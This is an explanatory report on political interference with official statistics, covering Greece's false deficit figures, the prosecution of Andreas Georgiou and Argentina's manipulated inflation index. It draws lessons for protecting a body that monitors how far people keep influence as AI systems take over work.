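# Political interference with statistical agencies and how to shield monitors of AI

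## What a statistical agency does and where it can be interfered with

Official statistics are figures, such as inflation, employment or the government deficit, that a public body produces under published methods for everyone's use. Most countries have a national statistical office, which is usually part of the state whose performance it measures. Some governments have exploited this. Greece reported false deficit figures and later prosecuted the statistician who corrected them, Argentina's government manipulated its inflation index from 2007, and in 2025 the US president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

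An AI monitor, meaning a body that regularly measures and reports how artificial intelligence affects society, will sooner or later publish a number that somebody powerful dislikes. Statistical offices have faced this problem for decades. Their experience applies to AI monitors only as far as the two kinds of body are alike, so it helps to know first how an ordinary official figure is produced.

### From raw records to a published number

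The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), the standard description of a statistical agency's work, divides that work into eight phases, from finding out what users need to evaluating the finished product. Production itself starts with source data, the raw records or survey answers from which statisticians calculate a figure. Some of this data comes from the agency's own surveys, but much of it comes from tax files, health registers, supermarket sales records and other data that outside organizations keep for their own purposes. The agency depends on those organizations to deliver the data on time and in full.

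Staff then look for duplicates, outliers, wrong codes and missing answers. Where a value is missing or plainly wrong, they may estimate it, which statisticians call imputation, and they flag every value they change. Next they weight the data, so that each item counts for as much as it should, and add it up. For example, households in an invented country spend 30 percent of their budget on food, 50 percent on housing and 20 percent on transport. Over a year, food prices rise by 10 percent and housing costs by 4 percent, while transport costs fall by 5 percent. Inflation is 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 4 − 0.20 × 5 = 4.0 percent.

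Before releasing a figure, statisticians compare it with earlier periods and other sources, and look into anything that does not fit. The agency then publishes it at a fixed time. Ministers and journalists may get an earlier briefing under an embargo, which bars them from passing the figure on before publication.

The number can still change after publication. A revision is the routine correction of an early estimate when more complete data arrive, and it can be large even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose an office publishes job growth once firms with 70 percent of all staff have answered its survey, and these firms report growth of 1 percent. The rest answer late, some because they are in trouble, and report a fall of 1 percent. The revised figure is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 percent. The office could have waited for all the answers, but users want early figures.

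The choice among accepted methods can greatly change a statistic. *Many shades of wrong*, by the political scientists Aragão and Linsi (2022), reports a calculation by Damgaard and Elkjaer of the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies. The result ranges from 22 to 156 percent of Denmark's GDP, depending on which internationally accepted method is used. Aragão and Linsi grant that the example may be extreme. But international manuals deliberately offer several methods because countries differ in their economies and their data, so there is often no single correct number that an honest office would have to report.

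People nonetheless act on the published number. Governments use inflation to adjust pensions and tax thresholds, and those in the European Union must keep their deficits within common limits. Investors consider the published deficit when deciding whether to lend, and some buy bonds whose payments rise with the official price index. If that index shows inflation of 3.4 percent instead of 4.0, the government pays lenders 600 million less that year on 100 billion of such debt. Courts use the same index to update old damages awards and settle disputes over indexed rents. The figure is useful in each case because neither side produced it to suit itself, which is no longer true if the government, often one of the sides, can choose it.

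### Professional independence

The rule of professional independence is meant to prevent such interference by letting statisticians alone decide on the methods, content and timing of releases. A government may still ask for figures on a new subject, and parliament still votes on the agency's budget.

The worldwide basis for the rule is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under Principle 2, agencies decide "according to strictly professional considerations" how they collect, process, store and present data. Principle 4 entitles them to comment on misuse of their figures. None of the ten covers release dates or the dismissal of an agency's head. The resolution's preamble leaves it to legal and institutional frameworks to guarantee the principles, so in practice their force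 depends on each country's own law.

The European Statistics Code of Practice, which the European Commission adopted as a recommendation in 2005, goes further. It now has 16 principles and 84 indicators, according to *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*, a page from STATEC, Luxembourg's statistics office. The first principle, professional independence, has eight indicators, which O'Hanlon (2026) sets out in *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics*. O'Hanlon, a former head of Ireland's statistics office, recalls that work on the Code coincided with doubts about key economic data in some countries. Indicator 1.4 gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Indicator 1.6 requires releases to be kept separate from political statements. Indicator 1.8 requires the law to list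 the grounds on which a head can lose the post, which may not include any that compromise professional independence.

European law has since made part of this binding. A 2009 regulation defined professional independence but left an exception for national institutional and budgetary arrangements. A 2015 amendment removed the exception, gave legal force to the head's sole responsibility and to the rule on dismissal, and barred heads from seeking or taking instructions from any government. The Code itself will be revised again, according to *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), a note on the Code's anniversary from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. A panel at the anniversary event discussed how the Code might reflect artificial intelligence.

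O'Hanlon holds that professional independence is a yes-or-no matter. That can be so even though a Danish figure can honestly be 22 or 156, because the rule settles who chooses among the defensible numbers but cannot make one of them the true one. An outsider who suspects interference therefore learns more by asking who picked the method, and why, than by asking whether the number is right.

### Six points of attack

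Interference is an attempt by someone with power over a measuring body to change, delay, suppress or discredit its findings for reasons other than accuracy. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau, defined it more narrowly, as attempts to gain partisan or regional advantage by shaping how a statistic is produced, against the judgment of a nonpartisan agency. Aragão and Linsi adopt his definition. The wider definition matters because a government can delay, suppress or discredit a statistic without changing how it is produced.

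*Overview of corruption in the production of statistics* (Rahman, 2020), a paper from Transparency International's helpdesk, notes that violations can arise at every stage from data collection to publication. A government can also interfere with an agency's staff, its money and the public's trust in it. In the illustrations that follow, all of them made up, the finance minister of the invented country would like its 4.0 percent inflation to be lower, or at least to go unnoticed.

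1. The source data: the tax authority, which holds the sales records behind the food prices, starts to deliver them six weeks late and without the two largest cities.
2. The method: the ministry presses the office to cut the weight of food from 30 to 20 percent and raise that of housing from 50 to 60. Inflation drops to 3.4 percent although every recorded price is accurate.
3. The head: the chief statistician has two years left to serve. The minister offers her an embassy abroad and gives her post to an economist from the party's last campaign.
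4. The staff and budget: the government moves the five people who understand housing costs to another ministry and does not replace them.
5. The release: the figure is due on the Tuesday before an election. The cabinet office asks for one more week of checks.
6. The reputation of the body: the figure comes out on time and unaltered, and the minister declares on television that the statisticians work for the opposition. Employers and unions begin to argue about which index to use in their wage talks.

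In practice an attacker will combine these methods. A new agency head can interfere in the first, second and fifth ways without further instruction from the ministry.

Aragão and Linsi instead classify manipulation by what happens to the number. A government can force the release of a figure that experts know is wrong. Where nobody knows the real figure, it can press for a convenient guess. It can push statisticians toward whichever accepted method gives the most pleasing result, as with the food weight above. Or it can leave the statisticians alone and change what they measure. For example, under rules that count cash payments, a ministry can shrink the year's deficit by paying its December bills in January. Professional independence doesn't prevent this last kind of manipulation, because the office calculates the smaller deficit correctly.

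The paper found outright falsification to be rare in its three cases (Greece, Argentina and Brazil). All three governments were caught, so the cases cannot show how common manipulation is. But crude falsification should be the easiest kind to catch, so if it is rare even among governments that were caught, a body that protects only against faked numbers is probably focused on the wrong threat.

### Honest error and lack of money

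The size of an error is a poor guide to whether anyone interfered with a figure. Even between rich countries, one side's recorded exports often don't match the other's recorded imports, though no one has cheated. The direction of errors over many releases is a better clue, because random errors go in both directions. Studies of EU budgets by De Castro and colleagues and by Gandrud and Hallerberg, which Aragão and Linsi review, found that first releases tend to understate the final public debt. Gandrud and Hallerberg found this especially before unscheduled elections.

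A lean in one direction is still weaker evidence of interference than it looks. In the job survey above, late answers from struggling firms would push the first estimate up whenever business is bad, even if no one interfered. The link to elections makes the debt figures suspicious, because there is no reason for slow paperwork to follow the political calendar. Most of the biases in this literature are also modest.

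A lack of resources is a separate problem from political interference. The European Code, as published by Eustat, the Basque statistics institute, lists adequate resources and professional independence as different principles, and an office can have either without the other. Morten Jerven's fieldwork in West African statistical offices found governments that did not know even roughly what their population or national income was. That can happen without interference, but an office that has to guess is easy to pressure, and its staff may not feel they are lying when they change a guess.

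A government can also interfere by cutting funding. A cut of a tenth to every ministry, including the statistical office, is decline rather than interference, but if only the price survey loses its money, two months after an unwelcome figure, interference is the likelier explanation. Few governments will write the reason down.

### What a monitor of human influence would measure

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that these systems now broadly deliver what people want, and argues that nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms, armies and offices cannot run without human work and thought. If AI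 takes over that work, people lose influence they had from being needed, which in turn weakens the influence of their votes and purchases. The damage then spreads from one system to another, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on shaping laws and opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps irreversibly. Ordinary competition between firms and between states would be enough to cause this, without any AI system plotting it.

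The argument about the state is that it depends on officials who use discretion, soldiers who can refuse an order and taxpayers who fund the treasury. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less reason to care about their citizens. The case rests mostly on such analogies and on reasoning about incentives. The main question is whether dependence on human labor keeps institutions responsive, or whether elections and courts could do so alone. Other researchers dispute the hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of both this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

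Both sides need measurements, and the 2025 paper proposes some. For the economy, it suggests AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises. For culture, it suggests the proportion of widely consumed content that people created. Its political indicators include the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes and security forces. The paper says that outside reference points are often lacking, and it leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them.

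Inflation figures mostly embarrass governments, but figures on AI would embarrass companies as well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI firms already have reason to resist some regulation while states compete to adopt the technology. The European Code asks that statistical offices be independent of private operators as well as government departments, though private operators have usually been the lesser worry.

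From here on, this report uses an invented monitor as an example. Each quarter, the example monitor reports what share of welfare-benefit decisions a human official examined and could have changed before they took effect. Its numbers are also invented.

Suppose the welfare department issues 200,000 decisions in one quarter to grant, refuse, cut or stop a benefit, and an AI system drafts them all. An official's name appears on 120,000. According to the computer logs, an official opened the file in 90,000 cases, and in 70,000 of those the official had both the authority and the time to change the outcome. The monitor counts only those 70,000 and publishes a figure of 35 percent. The department could count names instead and announce 60 percent without falsifying any records. It could also tell officials to open every file for ten seconds, which would greatly increase the number of opened files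 in the next quarter's logs.

The share would measure something that the hypothesis predicts will shrink. A low share would not prove the hypothesis, because it concerns one kind of decision in one department, and an official who could overrule the software may never do so. A minister who promised human review would want the share to be high, while the company that sold the system might prefer it low, as proof that the product needs no supervision. Both are well placed to act on these preferences, because the department and its supplier hold the logs.

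Shoppers have some idea of how prices are changing, whatever the index shows, but a person who gets a letter refusing a benefit cannot tell whether anyone read their file.

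## Greece: false deficit figures and the prosecution of the man who corrected them

A government deficit is about as hard for an outsider to check as a benefit decision. It is the amount by which public spending exceeds public revenue in a year, usually stated as a percentage of GDP. Accountants start with the working balance of the state budget, which is roughly what the treasury took in minus what it paid out. They add the balances of local government, the social security funds and other public bodies. Then they adjust the total to follow EU accounting rules, which count an expense when the government incurs it rather than when it pays.

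A hypothetical country has a GDP of 200 billion. Its treasury paid out 7 billion more than it collected, and its social security funds had a surplus of 2 billion. Together these give a deficit of 5 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Its public hospitals also received medicines worth 3 billion that they haven't paid for. Including those bills raises the deficit to 8 billion, or 4 percent. A ministry can report the lower figure by leaving out the hospital bills, without falsifying any payments.

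The EU limits government deficits to 3 percent of GDP. A country had to meet this limit, along with other tests, to adopt the euro, as Greece did in 2001. If a member later exceeds the limit, the other governments can demand budget cuts and eventually impose fines. Using the euro also let Greece borrow at interest rates close to Germany's. A government that reported a deficit of 2.5 percent instead of 4 therefore avoided supervision and reassured its lenders. The EU did not yet fine governments for false statistics.

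Every spring and autumn, each government sends Eurostat its deficit and debt for past years and a forecast for the current one. Eurostat checks the past figures and publishes them, adding a public reservation if it doubts them. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), neither Eurostat nor any other part of the Commission checked the forecasts.

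### Where the wrong figures came from

Greece had also reported false deficit figures before 2009. In March 2004 it reported deficits of 1.4 to 2.0 percent of GDP for 2000 to 2003. By September, after Eurostat had asked for new information and the Greek government had ordered an audit, the deficits for those years had been revised to between 3.7 and 4.6 percent, putting all four above the EU's 3 percent limit.

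For 2000, nearly all of the difference was military spending, worth 1.9 percent of GDP, that Greece had failed to record. For 2003, the largest item was overestimated tax revenue, followed by military spending and an exaggerated surplus in the social security funds. Eurostat identified eleven issues on which Greece had misreported, and its corrections went back to 1997, before Greece joined the euro. By October 2007, after further revisions, Greece put the 2003 deficit at 5.6 percent of GDP, more than three times the figure it first reported.

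Four Greek bodies supplied the numbers for the April 2009 report. The finance ministry, through its General Accounting Office, compiled the tables for central government and was fully responsible for the debt figures. The Single Payment Authority, also part of the ministry, reported grants from the EU. The National Statistical Service, as the statistical office was then called, covered local government and social security. The Bank of Greece compiled financial accounts for the whole economy. The European Commission noted that this division of labor is not uncommon in the EU.

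But the EU's rules on statistical methods bound only bodies named as statistical authorities, and Greece had named only the statistical service and the central bank. The rules therefore did not cover the finance ministry, although it supplied the tables for central government and had the most to gain from a low reported deficit. The statistical service could not push back because its independence from the ministry was not assured.

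The Commission found that officials had submitted incorrect data and broken accounting rules. Some had exchanged figures by phone, and some had no written documentation for them. Often nobody was clearly responsible for a given number. Greece's working balance for the previous year, the starting point for the deficit calculation, also went through unusual revisions. In most member states this balance changes little after the first report, according to the European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), an annex to the main report.

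The Commission blamed both technical weakness and political pressure, which are hard to separate after the fact when officials pass on figures by phone. In its account of 2009, however, it wrote of "deliberate misreporting". When Eurostat staff visited Athens that November, everyone at the meeting, including the Greek officials, agreed that the existing arrangements could not guarantee figures free from political interference.

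Between 2004 and 2009, Eurostat made ten visits to Greece and published five reservations about Greek data. It devoted more staff and missions to Greece than to any other member state, but still failed to detect the full extent of the interference. The Commission had asked for stronger powers after 2004, but the governments in the Council granted only some of them. Eurostat could make special inspection visits only where it saw a substantial risk, had to keep to statistical matters, and could deal only with the officials who prepared the deficit report. The rules relied on governments cooperating in good faith and had no provisions for fraud.

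Greece had also agreed to an action plan of technical improvements, and by late 2009 it had carried out most of them. The Commission judged that even full compliance would not have prevented the misreporting, because the plan dealt with how statisticians handled data, while the problems came largely from the data they received and from who controlled their work.

### From 3.7 to 15.4 percent

Greece's deficit for 2009 quadrupled on paper in about eighteen months.

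| Date | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP | What the figure was, and why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | The Greek government's plan |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | A new plan that allowed for the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions |
| Winter 2009–10 | about 12.7 | An estimate in the Commission's autumn forecast and Greece's updated budget program |
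| 22 April 2010 | 13.6 | The first figure for the completed year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | The revised figure from a new statistical office, after Eurostat had examined the methods on site |

The biggest jump in the reported deficit came with a change of government. Greece sent Eurostat one set of figures on 2 October 2009, held an election on 4 October, and sent a very different set on 21 October, the day before Eurostat was due to publish. Part of the increase for 2009 came from real overspending. The public wage bill exceeded its target by about 0.7 percent of GDP, and the outgoing government had carried out only part of the savings it announced in June, according to an opinion on Greece's budget plans from the European Commission (2010).

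The 2008 figure is better evidence of dishonesty than the failed 3.7 percent forecast, which was made early in a severe recession and could have been wrong without anybody lying. Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 percent in April 2009, after the year had ended, and Eurostat validated the figure. Six months later Greece reported 7.7 percent for the same year.

Eurostat refused to validate the October figures. In a decision of early 2010 (EUR-Lex), the Council of the EU put the 2009 deficit at 12¾ percent and warned that the Greek data could still be revised. When the figure of 13.6 percent came out in April, an EU official told reporters that nobody should be surprised, because both sides had understood the earlier number to be a forecast. He added, ForexLive (2010) reported, that the figures did not yet reflect swaps, financial contracts arranged by Goldman Sachs and meant to conceal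 government debt.

By then Greece was replacing its statistical service with a new and legally independent office, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its president in August 2010. In January the Commission had listed social security funds, hospital arrears and dealings between the government and public enterprises as unresolved, and had warned that further revisions might follow. Eurostat then sent another mission, after which Greece submitted new figures on 10 November, according to a European Parliament summary of that year's reporting. Georgiou's office now put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), a Greek news report on his eventual vindication. The year had been over for ten months, so the last 1.8-point increase came from a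 different count, not from new spending.

### Fifteen years of proceedings

A criminal investigation of Georgiou began in September 2011, according to *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* in Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine. The investigation led to two main cases. In one, prosecutors accused him of the felony of falsely certifying an inflated deficit for 2009 and so harming the state. In the other, they accused him of violating his duty by sending Eurostat the corrected figures for 2006 to 2009 without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board.

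Judges dismissed the felony case against Georgiou three times. Supreme Court prosecutors moved to annul each of the first two decisions. The chief prosecutor, Dimitriou, objected to one of them, arguing in part that it lacked reasoning, according to New Greek TV's *Chief prosecutor seeks reversal of ruling acquitting former ELSTAT chief*. In September 2018 an appeals prosecutor, Stelios Kostarelos, again recommended a trial, according to in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018). A council of appeals judges cleared Georgiou for the third time on 28 February 2019. Even then it was unclear whether prosecutors would try again, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021).

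The duty case went worse for him. Xafa (2025), an economist who once sat on the IMF's executive board, recounts it in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, writing as his defender. A first court acquitted Georgiou in 2016, but an appeals court tried him again for the same act in 2017, convicted him and gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years. The prosecutor at that trial argued that Georgiou had not consulted his fellow board members and had been an IMF employee at the time, according to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In a separate slander case, an appeals court found him liable, a decision that the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) condemned.

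Georgiou took his conviction for breach of duty to the European Court of Human Rights. In March 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (Xafa 2023, *Μία μαύρη κηλίδα στην ελληνική Δικαιοσύνη*). It did not decide whether the 15.4 percent deficit figure was right or whether the board should have voted. Amstat News reported in August 2023 that the Greek government had challenged the ruling and then withdrawn its challenge. Georgiou asked the Greek courts to reopen the case.

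The Supreme Court agreed two years later. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed the decision, and the American Statistical Association (2025) announced a hearing for 19 September 2025. At the hearing, the deputy prosecutor told the court that the 2017 judges had misinterpreted the European Statistics Code of Practice. He saw no grounds for a new trial and, according to Xafa, proposed that the court annul the conviction and end the prosecution.

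The court annulled the conviction in decision 922/2026. News of it spread on 14 September 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported it in Italy. *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* ("An end to a judicial nightmare"), an opinion column in the Greek daily *Ta Nea*, dates the decision to about a month earlier. According to the column, the judges held that the 2017 court had misinterpreted and misapplied the law, and that Georgiou had complied with it. The column is fiercely partisan and blames the Greek right for the whole affair, but its account of the reasoning matches the deputy prosecutor's proposal a year before.

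### Who decides on a release, the board or the head?

Nobody disputed that Georgiou sent the figures to Eurostat in November 2010 without a board vote. The prosecution argued that, as one member of ELSTAT's board, he owed his colleagues a say in such important figures. His defense relied on indicator 1.4 of the European Code, the "sole responsibility" clause.

The Code was partly a response to the Greek misreporting of 2004, after which EU finance ministers asked for minimum standards of independence for statistical offices. But the clause was not yet binding EU law in 2010, and in January of that year the European Commission described the Code as self-regulatory. Georgiou therefore needed another law that gave the clause legal force in a criminal court. According to the *Ta Nea* column, the Supreme Court relied on a Greek law that required ELSTAT to follow the Code. On this reading, a board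 vote on the figures would itself have broken the rules.

Greek judges could have asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the Code. Xafa faults them for implicitly refusing to do so and for ignoring European officials' testimony in Georgiou's favor.

There is a reasonable case for a board, because a single head can make mistakes and is easier to replace or intimidate than several people. A government that controls the head also controls everything the head decides alone. But a board vote lets members block a result they may not be competent to judge, and if politicians choose some of the members, they gain a legal way to block an unwelcome figure. Voting is also a poor way to settle whether unpaid hospital bills count as spending. A board can question the head's reasoning and publish its objections without deciding the number, which would have met the fair part of the complaint against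 Georgiou.

### Did Georgiou inflate the deficit?

In the felony case, prosecutors alleged that the 2009 deficit figure was too high and had helped push Greece into its bailout programs, the EU and IMF loans that came with deep budget cuts. There were some grounds for suspicion. A new government gains from making the deficit it inherits look large, and the upward revisions of 2004 and 2009 both followed elections that changed the party in power. Georgiou had also come from the IMF, one of the lenders.

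The dates are strong evidence against the accusation. Greece agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, Georgiou took office in August, and his figure came out in November. The official deficit had risen from 3.7 to 13.6 percent before he took office, which was about 85 percent of the total increase to 15.4 percent. His figure could still have deepened the cuts, and according to Xafa, many in New Democracy, the center-right party that had governed until October 2009, believed it did. That version of the accusation depends on the 15.4 percent figure being wrong.

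Xafa writes that the European institutions and successive Greek governments fully validated Georgiou's figures, and that ELSTAT still uses the same methodology. Eurostat's approval alone does not prove the figures right, because Eurostat had also validated the false 5.0 percent for 2008. The conduct of the Greek governments is stronger evidence. New Democracy and the left-wing Syriza both held power while the cases were running, and on Xafa's account both kept his figures, even though she describes politicians of both parties as attached to the story of an inflated deficit. They had access to the ministry's books, and a lower number for 2009 that survived Eurostat's inspection would have embarrassed the lenders and helped convict Georgiou.

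Georgiou's IMF connection was a good reason to have someone else check his work, but it doesn't show that the work was wrong. It is also not obvious why lenders would want to exaggerate the deficit of a country they had to finance. EU officials repeatedly denounced the prosecution and said that Georgiou had done his job properly. In August 2016, Protothema's *EU to issue supportive statement for ex-ELSTAT head Georgiou* (2016) cited a Reuters report that the EU was about to speak up for him. The Greek courts still convicted him the following year.

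### Before and after 2010

Before 2010, interference affected the source data, the method and the release of the deficit figures. The ministry supplied wrong numbers, officials misapplied the accounting rules, and the October 2009 figures arrived too late for Eurostat to examine them in detail. There was little need to attack the head of the statistical office, who was not independent.

After 2010 the attacks targeted the head of ELSTAT and the office's reputation, and the dispute over its board became an attack on the right to release figures. The prosecutions left the published deficit unchanged but punished the person who had published it, as any later head would have noticed.

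Correcting the figures was more dangerous than falsifying them partly because the false figures had no clear author. The Commission complained of "diffuse personal responsibilities" in the old system, and recommended that senior officials answer personally for their data and that agencies certify their figures with a signature. This was good advice, since it is much harder to pass on a convenient guess under one's own name. But it also meant that prosecutors knew exactly whom to charge over the 15.4 percent figure, at a time when the Greek courts had not yet accepted that he was entitled to act alone.

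The timing also worked against Georgiou. The low figures had done no visible harm while they lasted, but the corrected one came out during cuts for which many people wanted someone to blame. Xafa thinks he was a scapegoat for politicians of both left and right. The *Ta Nea* column accuses mainly the right, and argues that clearing Georgiou would also have vindicated the Pasok government, which had taken the first loans. Both are opinion pieces by his supporters, so their account of the motives is a plausible inference.

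Of the two main cases, the one alleging that the deficit figure was false failed every time judges examined it. The other led to a conviction that lasted until 2026, but it concerned procedure, so the prosecution did not have to show any error in the figures.

The example monitor could be in Georgiou's position from its first release. If the welfare department has been announcing that officials review 60 percent of benefit decisions, the monitor's figure of 35 percent is a correction that people will take as an accusation. The department may find it easier to question whether the monitor's director was allowed to publish without a vote than to argue about computer logs. The law that creates the monitor should settle that question before the first figure appears. Georgiou had a written rule on his side, and the Greek courts still took until 2026 to apply it.

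## Argentina: the manipulated inflation index and the index delayed in 2026

Argentina's government took over its statistical office, the National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC), whereas in Greece a ministry passed false data to a weak office. From 2007 to 2015 INDEC published inflation rates far below the real ones, and the government fined private economists who published higher estimates. In February 2026 a different government postponed an update of the price index. This second episode is harder to judge because nobody has shown that any recorded price was false.

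### How to lower a price index

A consumer price index measures how much the cost of a typical household's purchases has changed. Price collectors record the prices of the same items in the same shops each month, and statisticians average the changes in two steps, as Cavallo (2013) describes in *Online and official price indexes*. First, within each narrow category, such as bread, they divide each item's new price by its old one, multiply the n results together and take the nth root. Then they average the categories, weighting each by its share of household spending, as in the earlier example of food, housing and transport.

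Suppose the prices of three loaves of bread rise by 30, 20 and 1 percent. The product is 1.30 × 1.20 × 1.01 = 1.576, and its cube root is 1.164, so the price of bread has risen by an average of 16.4 percent. The third price barely rose because that loaf is on a government list of controlled prices.

Someone who wants a lower inflation figure can change the sample, the prices or the weights. Dropping the first loaf from the sample lowers the increase to 10.1 percent. If shops have run out of the controlled loaf, the average increase for the two loaves people can still buy is 24.9 percent, but entering the controlled loaf's listed price anyway brings the figure back down to 16.4 percent. The hypothetical finance minister discussed earlier changed the weights by cutting the share of food. Leaving the weights unchanged for twenty years also lowers the figure if households now spend more on the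 goods whose prices are rising fastest.

### The takeover of INDEC

Argentine inflation reached double digits in 2005, and the next year the government imposed price controls and organized boycotts of some retailers. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that the government also pressed INDEC's staff to change their methods. It wanted to know which shops the price collectors visited, which would have let officials pressure those shops. It also wanted automatic substitutions that would reduce the weight of items with higher inflation, and it asked INDEC to use prices from the control lists even when the goods were not available.

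In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, tried to get individual price records that were confidential by law. In October he hired a market research firm to produce an alternative index. In January 2007 INDEC's director announced that Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, would spend a month at the institute checking the latest estimates. Paglieri halted publication of the index for greater Buenos Aires. In February the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician whose team calculated the index, and gave Paglieri her job.

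Replacing the people in charge of the calculation changed the reported inflation rate within weeks. Monthly inflation had been 1.1 percent in January, and INDEC reported 0.4 percent for February. Compounded over a year, those rates come to 14 percent and about 5 percent.

INDEC's director resigned in March. In July the government fired Cynthia Pok, who ran the national household survey. In September INDEC altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publication. The agency stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced "methodological changes" that it never explained, so outsiders could no longer retrace the calculation.

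INDEC's employees told the public what had happened, which made people suspicious of the index early on. They began monthly protests in February 2007 and went on strike in July. They took pay cuts in January 2008, and that May government supporters physically attacked some of them at the finance ministry.

The federal government pressed the provinces to manipulate their own price indexes or stop publishing them, but provinces outside its political camp kept publishing independent ones. Bevacqua started a private index that followed INDEC's old method, and Cavallo's project at MIT built one from online supermarket prices. By 2012, official inflation had ranged from 5 to 11 percent a year since 2007, while independent estimates were more than double that, according to The Economist's *Official statistics* (2012).

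In February 2011 Moreno sent letters to more than half a dozen private consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines, according to *ARGENTINA*, a GlobalCapital magazine report from the time. Most refused, and in March the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government wrote again and threatened to prosecute consultants who kept publishing their estimates. Meanwhile a new figure, the Congress index, had begun to circulate. It averaged the private estimates, so it did not identify any individual consultant.

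Moreno sent the consultants' answers to INDEC for review, so the institute whose figures they had contradicted got to judge their work. INDEC had not explained its own changes. Asking economists to explain their methods is still reasonable, because a public that relies on private estimates should want to know how they were made.

### What the gap cost bondholders

Small differences in annual inflation compound quickly. For supermarket goods from October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo found average annual inflation of 8.38 percent in the official data and 20.14 percent in online prices. The table applies both rates for four years, starting from a price level of 100. The last column shows how much of its buying power a bond keeps if its value rises with the official index while actual prices rise at the online rate.

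| After | Official price level | Online price level | Buying power left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 108.4 | 120.1 | 90% |
| 2 years | 117.5 | 144.3 | 81% |
| 3 years | 127.3 | 173.4 | 73% |
| 4 years | 138.0 | 208.3 | 66% |

An investor who lent the government 100 pesos through a bond that promised protection against inflation would get back 138 pesos after four years, plus interest. Goods that cost 100 pesos at the start would by then cost 208, so the repaid principal would have lost about a third of its purchasing power.

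This example is simplified, because rates varied from year to year and real bonds followed the whole index, not just supermarket goods. But the recorded totals are similar to those in the example. Over the three and a half years, the official index rose by 35 percent and the online one by more than 100 percent.

The government paid less on its inflation-linked bonds in the short run. But its own pension funds held most of them, so much of the saving came at their expense. Investors soon noticed the manipulation and the price of the bonds fell. New loans became more expensive, and in 2008 the government paid 15 percent interest on debt that it sold to Venezuela. Cavallo and colleagues also link the takeover to falling bank deposits and an outflow of capital, which led to currency controls in 2011. A global financial crisis hit in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of this the false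 statistics caused.

The manipulated inflation figures distorted other statistics. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated poverty in early 2011 at 25.9 percent, compared with the official 9.9 percent. Economic growth would have been 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent, because statisticians subtract inflation to calculate real growth. Overstating growth was a problem for the government because it also owed money on securities that paid out only if GDP grew fast enough. Cavallo and colleagues write that the government falsified GDP as well, partly to avoid this payment.

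### How people used figures they distrusted

Argentines could not write contracts in foreign currency or link them to inflation, so they needed their own estimate of inflation whenever they signed a lease or negotiated wages. After 2007 their expectations quickly moved from the official rate toward the unofficial ones. They may have ignored the official figure, or they may have read it and corrected for the bias.

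Cavallo and colleagues ran a survey experiment in December 2012 to find out which. They told respondents that inflation was 10, 20 or 30 percent and attributed the figure to either an official or an unofficial source, choosing the figure and the source at random. So many estimates were in circulation that they could do this without deceiving anyone. They then asked respondents what they thought inflation was, what they expected it to be, and how confident they were about the current rate.

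The researchers expected people to behave like Bayesian learners, who adjust their beliefs in proportion to how much they trust new information. For example, a woman who thinks inflation is 25 percent might hear an official figure of 10 percent. If she believes official figures are 10 points too low, she reads it as 20 percent and lowers her estimate somewhat. She may also start to suspect that the bias is larger than she thought.

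The results fitted this model. Respondents took the official rate into account, since those who heard 10 percent gave lower estimates than those who heard 20, and those who heard 30 gave higher ones. An official rate of 10 percent had about the same effect as an unofficial rate of 20, and an official 20 about the same as an unofficial 30. Official inflation had consistently been about 10 points below independent estimates, and respondents corrected for roughly that amount.

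People could correct for the bias in the official index because it was steady and newspapers often put inflation on their front pages. Under these conditions, a statistic can keep some of its value even after the government has falsified it. If the bias had changed unpredictably, or if there had been no other estimates, people would have had little basis for correcting the official figure.

Respondents also reacted nearly twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even when the news came from unofficial sources. The researchers discuss whether years of manipulated figures had caused this. If so, the manipulation also harms a later, honest government, because people will be slow to believe that inflation has fallen.

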